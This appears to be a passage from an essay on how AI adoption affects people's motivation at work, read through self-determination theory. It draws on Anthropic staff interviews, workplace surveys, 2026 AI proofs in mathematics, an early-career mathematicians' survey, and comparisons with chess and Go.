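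Others missed the craft. An employee with 25 years of programming experience called the change the end of an era and said feeling competent at coding was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another said a day of prompting Claude was much less fulfilling than putting on music and writing the code. A third missed the flow state of reorganising code but would gladly give it up for the extra productivity. Anthropic suggests that people's reactions depend on which parts of software engineering they find most meaningful. This is close to the distinction between identified regulation and intrinsic motivation.

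Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest because it sells Claude. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, and their answers weren't anonymous. Staff therefore had reasons to be positive about the company's product, and their productivity estimates deserve some scepticism. Their complaints about lost craft are harder to dismiss, because neither they nor their employer had much to gain from them. Comments that AI will end up doing everything are easier to discount because, although gloomy about the staff's future, they make the product look good.

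The data are also from August 2025, when employees still kept most design decisions and high-level thinking for themselves. Many said that boundary kept shifting. Over the previous six months, the share of sessions with the company's coding tool that involved design or planning had risen from 1% to 10%. Claude now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, so some employees who were happy to delegate the boring tasks in 2025 may since have delegated the interesting ones too.

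Other studies of technical staff also report mixed effects. Cajander, Bergqvist and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Work Engagement*, found that IT professionals felt more competent when software took over routine tasks and let them concentrate on more complex ones. But they also had to keep learning and adapting, which made it harder to stay engaged and to master anything.

Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, interviewed 11 engineers at an American company in the summer of 2023. Junior and senior engineers felt that AI affected their three needs differently. Schmitt and colleagues stress that juniors need ownership of their work to develop skills, while seniors need to exercise responsibility. They also challenge the common prediction that AI will deskill engineers, because their interviewees were protecting their expertise. But those engineers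 could still choose whether to use AI. SoftHouse's staff also protected their skills, under more pressure and with more capable software.

### Fewer questions between colleagues

AI can affect relationships at work even if nobody minds using it. Anthropic's interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One asked more questions than ever but took 80–90% of them to Claude. About half said collaboration in their team hadn't changed, and some were glad not to be taking up other people's time.

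A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they now got better answers and learned faster. The engineer had lost a way of mattering to them, even though their competence had grown. A survey that measured only whether employees could get help when they needed it would miss this loss, because relatedness also comes from giving help.

Zach Mercurio, a researcher who advises companies on leadership, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2026 that a manager at a building materials company had told him people no longer asked him anything because they asked Copilot instead. The manager wondered, "What's my point?" Mercurio also drew on a survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab, whose results appear in SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026).

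| Statement | Workers who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI takes the place of a teammate when I need quick information | 83% |
| Teammates come to me less often because they go to AI first | 49% |
| AI takes the place of a teammate for a routine conversation or check-in | 37% |
| I habitually go to AI rather than to my colleagues | 20% |

SmarterArticles identifies BetterUp Labs and the Stanford lab as the survey's organisers but doesn't name a funder. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it stands to gain if they worry about how connected their staff feel.

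Half the workers think colleagues ask them fewer questions because of AI, yet only a fifth habitually turn to AI themselves. Both could be true, because one person who stops asking may have been asking several colleagues, and people can ask colleagues somewhat less without habitually turning to AI. But workers can't see where their colleagues take their questions, so some may blame AI for a drop that has other causes, such as remote work or a reorganisation.

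People seem to choose AI over colleagues mostly for convenience. In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, the most common reason was that AI is available at any hour (42%), followed by its speed and quality (30%) and its endless supply of ideas (28%). The students at Victoria had similar motives. One preferred to ask AI rather than a teammate or teacher because of deadlines. Cassee and colleagues report that Salomon and colleagues surveyed 349 students and interviewed 24 in another course, and found that students consulted AI before their teammates and worked together less directly as a result.

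Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily frustrate the need for relatedness. At SoftHouse, Alami and colleagues found less evidence of problems with relatedness than with autonomy or competence, although some people hid how they used AI because they feared their coworkers' judgement. Participants in Frenzel-Piasentin and colleagues' focus groups said AI helped people collaborate and overcome communication barriers, but also caused friction and left some feeling less connected.

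The effect on colleagues may depend largely on which questions people stop asking them. One Anthropic employee needed the team 80% less than before but still went to colleagues for the remaining 20%, which the employee described as crucial. A specialist who gets only those harder questions may feel more valued than before. The loss is likely to be greater for someone like Mercurio's manager, if everyday questions were his main evidence that other people needed him.

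## Mathematicians and scientists as AI takes over research tasks

Specialists can still feel needed if AI answers the everyday questions and leaves them the hard ones. But in 2026, AI began to answer some of the hardest questions in mathematics, which makes the field the toughest test so far of whether people stay motivated once machines surpass them. Mathematicians also tend to choose their work out of interest, much as Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the chance to do science.

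In *Math 2.0*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that AI advanced so quickly in mathematics because computers can check proofs, writing proofs requires no laboratory, and most earlier research is available in digital form. He adds that AI does far worse at tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data to learn from. AI may therefore advance more slowly in other professions.

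### What AI proved in 2026

In May a language model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Days later, Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). He urged the audience to ask why they did mathematics. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

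On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, including complete solutions to about 235 and solutions to special cases of another 100. For 42% of the problems, the company supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It soon withdrew three of the proofs.

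In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Tao had estimated a month earlier that humans and AI would prove it around 2050.

Most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems remained unsolved, so mathematicians had plenty left to work on. But anyone who chose a well-known problem now had to consider that AI might solve it first.

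### The early-career survey

The best-known mathematicians had secure jobs, and three graduate students at MIT thought the public debate neglected people who didn't. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed their own department and then a wider group, using an anonymous online form open from 17 September to 8 October. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it round their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats.

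In all, 268 people replied from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. Most worked in pure mathematics.

One question was whether they felt "more or less motivated to work on research" as a result of AI developments. Another was, "If you use AI for your research, do you enjoy doing so?" A third was whether their probability of "continuing in academic math" after their current position had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". The table adds two related questions, on permanent jobs and on AI solving a problem they had worked on.

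| Topic | People who answered | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation for research | 263 | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 230 | 55% don't enjoy it | 31% enjoy it |
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 266 | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can become permanent | 262 | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | 264 | 77% unhappy, including 86 people "very unhappy" | 6 people "very happy" |

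Brandenberger and colleagues state the figure for staying in mathematics, 69.9%, in their text and present the other answers as charts. The remaining percentages come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), which report them from the charts.

Press accounts have exaggerated some of the results. DeepTech's headline says that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting, but the question was only about the direction of change. The 70% would include both a student whose chance of staying had fallen from 95% to 90% and one who had already applied for a job at a bank. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

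Of the people who answered the question about whether they enjoy using AI, 55% said they don't. That is about 126 people, or just under half of everyone surveyed. Some of the others hardly use AI, perhaps because they would dislike it even more.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey is not rigorous science and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. Distressed people probably had more reason to respond than people who were content with their work. The survey therefore can't show what share of young mathematicians have lost motivation, but about 200 of them said they had.

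Nearly all the replies came before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Opinions may have become more negative since then, or people may have begun to adjust. One respondent thought many mathematicians were grieving and would feel more positive with time.

### Lost interest or fear for jobs

The motivation question doesn't distinguish between kinds of motivation. A student who loves geometry but no longer expects to find a job in it could truthfully say she is less motivated. A student with a guaranteed job who has begun to find research dull could say the same, but only this second student has lost intrinsic motivation.

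The percentages don't show whether worry about jobs caused the loss of motivation, because nearly everyone in the field was worried. Only about 62 people did not expect a harder search for a permanent job, so even if all of them had lost motivation, at least two-thirds of the roughly 200 people who were less motivated must also have been worried about jobs. A useful next step would be to compare the motivation of those 62 people with that of the rest.

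Some respondents wrote about money in their comments. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc. Another said most of their anxiety about AI came from not knowing whether they could find a job.

Others described losing enjoyment or pride in their work. One respondent enjoyed "maximum AI" mathematics less than their usual activities and might prefer to leave for that reason. Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed struggling with a problem, which they called "very fun and rewarding". A third had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs discovered by AI. They considered the results nice and good for their CV, "but I am not proud of them". AI had improved this respondent's job prospects, so fear of unemployment can't explain the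 lack of pride, which closely resembles the achievement gap that philosophers have described.

Brandenberger and colleagues came closer to separating the two when they asked people whether they would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. This means turning a machine-verified proof into something the community understands, through talks, surveys, conversations and textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half said no. Since the question was about wanting the career, these people seem to be rejecting the work itself. But some respondents doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale, and others may have had that in mind when they answered. The wording may also have put people off, as one respondent objected to "digestion" as a term that AI companies had introduced.

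The result is puzzling at first, because respondents had chosen deep understanding and creating or enjoying beauty more often than problem-solving as their favourite parts of mathematics, and one would expect people who love understanding to enjoy digesting proofs. One respondent explained it by comparing an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The respondent could walk across it and trust every plank, but had never touched the rock in the valley and didn't know why the bridge had to be there. On this account, mathematicians come to understand a problem largely by exploring dead ends, so someone who starts from the finished proof misses part of what they wanted.

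Not everyone agreed. For some respondents, AI removes obstacles to what they enjoy. One was fairly relaxed about AI making the discoveries, because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another could now get answers without waiting to see a supervisor, so they understood papers much faster.

Most respondents used AI in ways that sound like augmentation. Radar Digital reports that, of those who described their uses, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes, and only 13% to generate complete proofs. More than half of these users didn't enjoy this sort of help, although the surveys and experiments on other kinds of work suggest that people should like it.

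Competition may explain the difference. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI for mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with those who did. Another said their supervisor expected them to use it heavily. Among those who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves. Some of them may be enthusiasts, but anyone who pays for software they dislike so as not to fall behind is acting from external regulation.

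### Keeping ideas secret

Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour about someone's project can now prompt others to use a huge amount of AI on the problem. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

Some respondents already share less of their work. One loved sharing unfinished work but was now afraid to, and others said they posted less online or no longer dared to list open problems in their papers. A member of one research group described presenting a visiting graduate student with a problem that the group had agreed among themselves to work on in the traditional way. The visitor later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof, without having said that they would try this. In DeepTech's version, the visitor had also agreed to avoid AI, but the respondent's account doesn't include this agreement.

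Relationships with senior colleagues could suffer too. Several professors had sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another respondent had noticed professors referring students to AI when they asked for human help.

In self-determination theory, these would count as threats to relatedness, and the proof-checking case would also count as a threat to competence. They could make mathematics less enjoyable even for someone who never used AI and had a permanent job. But they depend heavily on how universities distribute credit. If being first to publish mattered less, mathematicians would have less reason to hide their ideas.

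### Grief and excitement

Established professors are a useful comparison because they can lose interest in mathematics without fearing for their jobs. Some have reacted with grief. "They have annihilated my field of research," said Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, after OpenAI's October release. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, reports that he cried that night and woke his daughter. OpenAI's list included every major open problem he had ever publicly mentioned.

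Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes were writing to people like him. Thompson concludes that mathematics is both a craft and a conversation, and that the AI companies have advanced the craft while interrupting the conversation. In the theory's terms, part of this grief is about relatedness to people who lived two thousand years ago or haven't been born yet. Strogatz also said he was exhilarated on some days.

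Other mathematicians were mostly excited or impressed. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the days after the October release. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that were "so different, they could not be farther apart", and was stunned by how creative the solutions were. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, also praises the "beautiful new ideas" that AI was already producing.

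Two observers found the general mood more positive than people expected. A reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised that many were optimistic. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found most responses on two mathematical blogs positive and encouraging. But both wrote before the October release, Avigad just one day before it. People who write essays for blogs are also unlikely to be typical, and many are professors.

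The early-career survey took place at about the same time as Avigad was writing, so timing alone doesn't explain its much gloomier results. Job security may explain much of the difference. Older mathematicians have also had the satisfaction of proving theorems before AI could, which students may never have. Testing these explanations would require asking both groups the same questions. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invites mathematicians to write about their feelings and circumstances. One commenter would have preferred statistics comparing opinions by career stage and employment. Hagen replied that others were planning such a survey with the help of social scientists.

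Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, describes a November panel at MIT where opinions were still divided. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said at the panel that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years. If she is right, mathematicians' early reactions are a poor guide to how they will feel once they have had time to find new ways of working.

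### Whether the distress comes from ego

In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, a guest essay published on Tao's blog in November, Karthik, Sahai and Xue (2026) blame the distress on how mathematicians value themselves. They start from the view that mathematical truths exist whether or not anybody discovers them, as there were infinitely many primes before anyone proved it. The worth of a mathematician's work would then lie in helping people understand these truths, and it wouldn't matter whose name was on the theorem.

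Universities measure mathematicians by their publications, citations and awards, and mathematicians have learned to judge themselves the same way. If a person's worth depends on producing results, a machine that produces better ones threatens that worth. Karthik and colleagues think this problem is older than AI, which has only exposed it. They also reject the popular consolation that humans will always have better intuition or taste, because someone who values her taste because machines lack it still ties her worth to being better than a machine.

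This fits part of self-determination theory well. A mathematician who proves theorems to show how clever she is acts from introjected regulation, even if nobody is pressing her. The free-choice experiments of 1991 suggested that people can persist at a task for the sake of their egos without enjoying it. Mathematicians who care mainly about being the best would have an unstable source of motivation with or without AI.

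The argument also holds without its controversial premise, because someone who thinks people invent mathematics can still care more about understanding it than about getting credit.

However, the essay leaves out the enjoyment of finding things out for oneself. Karthik and colleagues compare mathematicians to palaeontologists, who use great imagination to find fossils that were there all along. A palaeontologist who received a warehouse of perfectly labelled fossils might be delighted as a scientist and still miss the digging. She wouldn't have to be vain, because the need for competence doesn't require being admired or being better than everyone else. The respondent who missed struggling with problems was describing this kind of loss.

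Sahai, who co-wrote the essay, recalls something awkward for its argument in an earlier article. Some of his fellow students could understand new mathematics but took much longer than the best in the class, and almost all of them eventually gave up on research. They may have left because their job prospects were poor or because they were comparing themselves with others. Either way, understanding beautiful ideas wasn't enough to keep them in research. Sahai now expects everyone in the field to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up.

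Advice to care less about achievement is also easier to follow with a permanent job. Hiring committees may still count a student's publications even if she stops counting them herself. One survey respondent was tired of "tenured professors pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding", which did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, partly answer this objection. They too want mathematicians to move away from what they call "ownership culture", but they propose that university hiring committees rely less on papers and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. This would give young mathematicians a practical reason to spend time on understanding.

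Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, shows that a field can lose its appeal even without AI. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify all finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and in 1983 he announced, somewhat prematurely, that it was complete. Interest declined because the famous problem was gone, although many rich questions remained. Calegari argues that mathematicians should go back to the paths that AI's proofs bypass, and that universities should reward them for it.

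The precedent supports Karthik and colleagues to some extent, since mathematicians were still free to enjoy studying groups. But a famous problem offers a common goal and a reason to talk to each other as well as glory, so its solution may leave even researchers who don't seek glory with less to enjoy.

Calegari's own interests illustrate the more hopeful possibility. He has wondered about the number ζ(3) since he was 15. Roger Apéry proved that it is irrational, meaning that it can't be written as a fraction. The proof has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper theory, which interests him much more than the conclusion. Someone with this kind of curiosity could gain a great deal from AI, at least until AI supplies the deeper theory too.

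If Karthik and colleagues are right, people who care least about credit should be the least distressed. Brandenberger and colleagues could partly test this by comparing respondents who said they loved understanding to those who said they loved solving problems.

### Other sciences

For *Don’t let AI steal all the joy* (2026), *Nature* asked its newsletter readers in July 2026 which parts of their job they liked and didn't want to hand over to AI. This question comes closer to measuring intrinsic motivation than the many surveys that ask only whether AI is useful. But volunteers who reply to it have already thought of something they want to keep. Their answers can help identify the tasks that scientists enjoy, but can't show how many scientists would happily hand over everything, or whether those who have handed tasks over enjoy their work less.

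In the satirical essay *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), the theoretical particle physicist Rikab Gambhir imagines physicists who accept free AI and can at last devote themselves to publishing papers "instead of doing physics". The satire describes a plausible danger. If scientists' careers depend on papers, AI can improve their careers while taking away the activity that attracted them to science.

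One researcher in the early-career survey, who mostly writes code, felt both more and less motivated. AI had made the coding dozens or even hundreds of times more efficient, so the researcher could test ideas quickly. But it also wrote more code than they could review and made many small decisions differently from how they would have. They sometimes found the loss of control depressing.

In November 2024, a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to provide better evidence on other sciences. It described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in random order. He claimed that the tool led to many more discoveries, but that 82% of the scientists reported being less satisfied with their work, mainly because they were less creative and made less use of their skills. Newspapers and researchers quoted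 the 82% figure widely. Random assignment in real scientific jobs would have made the study close to ideal evidence for the argument that automation threatens motivation.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The 82% figure is therefore no evidence that AI makes scientists less satisfied. A survey with a biased sample still contains some information because real people answered it, but MIT doesn't trust even where this data came from. Discrediting the paper doesn't show that scientists like working with AI, either.

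### Chess and Go

Optimists often point to board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Enormous numbers of people still play chess, and the best players still have large audiences. People also kept playing Go after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals now study AI systems' moves to improve their own.

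Self-determination theory can explain this fairly easily. A chess player's opponent is usually a person of about the same strength, so she can still win, improve and enjoy the company. Tournaments forbid help from computers. Every game begins from the same position, no matter how many games machines have played. All three needs can therefore be satisfied much as they were in 1990.

Lee Sedol, who retired because he could no longer be the best, is the well-known exception. Karthik and colleagues consider this sort of motivation fragile. Computers have also changed chess at the highest level. Magnus Carlsen, the leading player of his generation, has promoted a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, partly because players now prepare the normal openings so thoroughly with computers.

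Research differs from these games because researchers want new results. A chess player loses nothing when a computer wins a game against someone else, but once an AI proves a theorem, no mathematician can be the first to prove it. Tao compares good open problems to a nonrenewable resource that mathematicians and AI companies are using up.

The German Mathematical Society argued in November, DeepTech reports, that mathematics isn't a closed system like a board game, which a machine can master through training. This suggests that mathematicians won't run out of questions, and Tao likewise expects the frontier to keep expanding. But the questions people already care about could still be scarce, even if there are infinitely many problems. And new questions only help someone who wants to be first if AI doesn't answer them faster.

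Mathematicians also have no referee to enforce limits on AI use, as chess players do. The research group that agreed to work in the traditional way had adopted something like a tournament rule, but their agreement didn't bind their visitor. Chess audiences pay to watch people, while research funders mostly pay for results, and funders who care only about results have little reason to prefer human ones.

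The chess analogy works better for people who mainly want to understand. A machine can't understand something for them, just as it can't play their chess games for them. If AI has already solved a problem, they can still work on it without looking at the answer, as students do with exercises. But most chess players are amateurs, so the popularity of chess is much better evidence that people will keep enjoying mathematics than that they will be able to make a living from it.

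Etingof and Gerovitch's proposals would make academic careers a little more like chess, because a candidate in an oral examination or a discussion at the blackboard shows what she herself understands, and the committee compares her with other people. This could make her own skill matter again. But it would also mean more evaluation, and in the experiments that Deci and Ryan reviewed, evaluation tended to reduce people's interest in what they were doing. The effect on candidates' motivation would therefore depend a lot on whether they experienced it as a conversation or a test.
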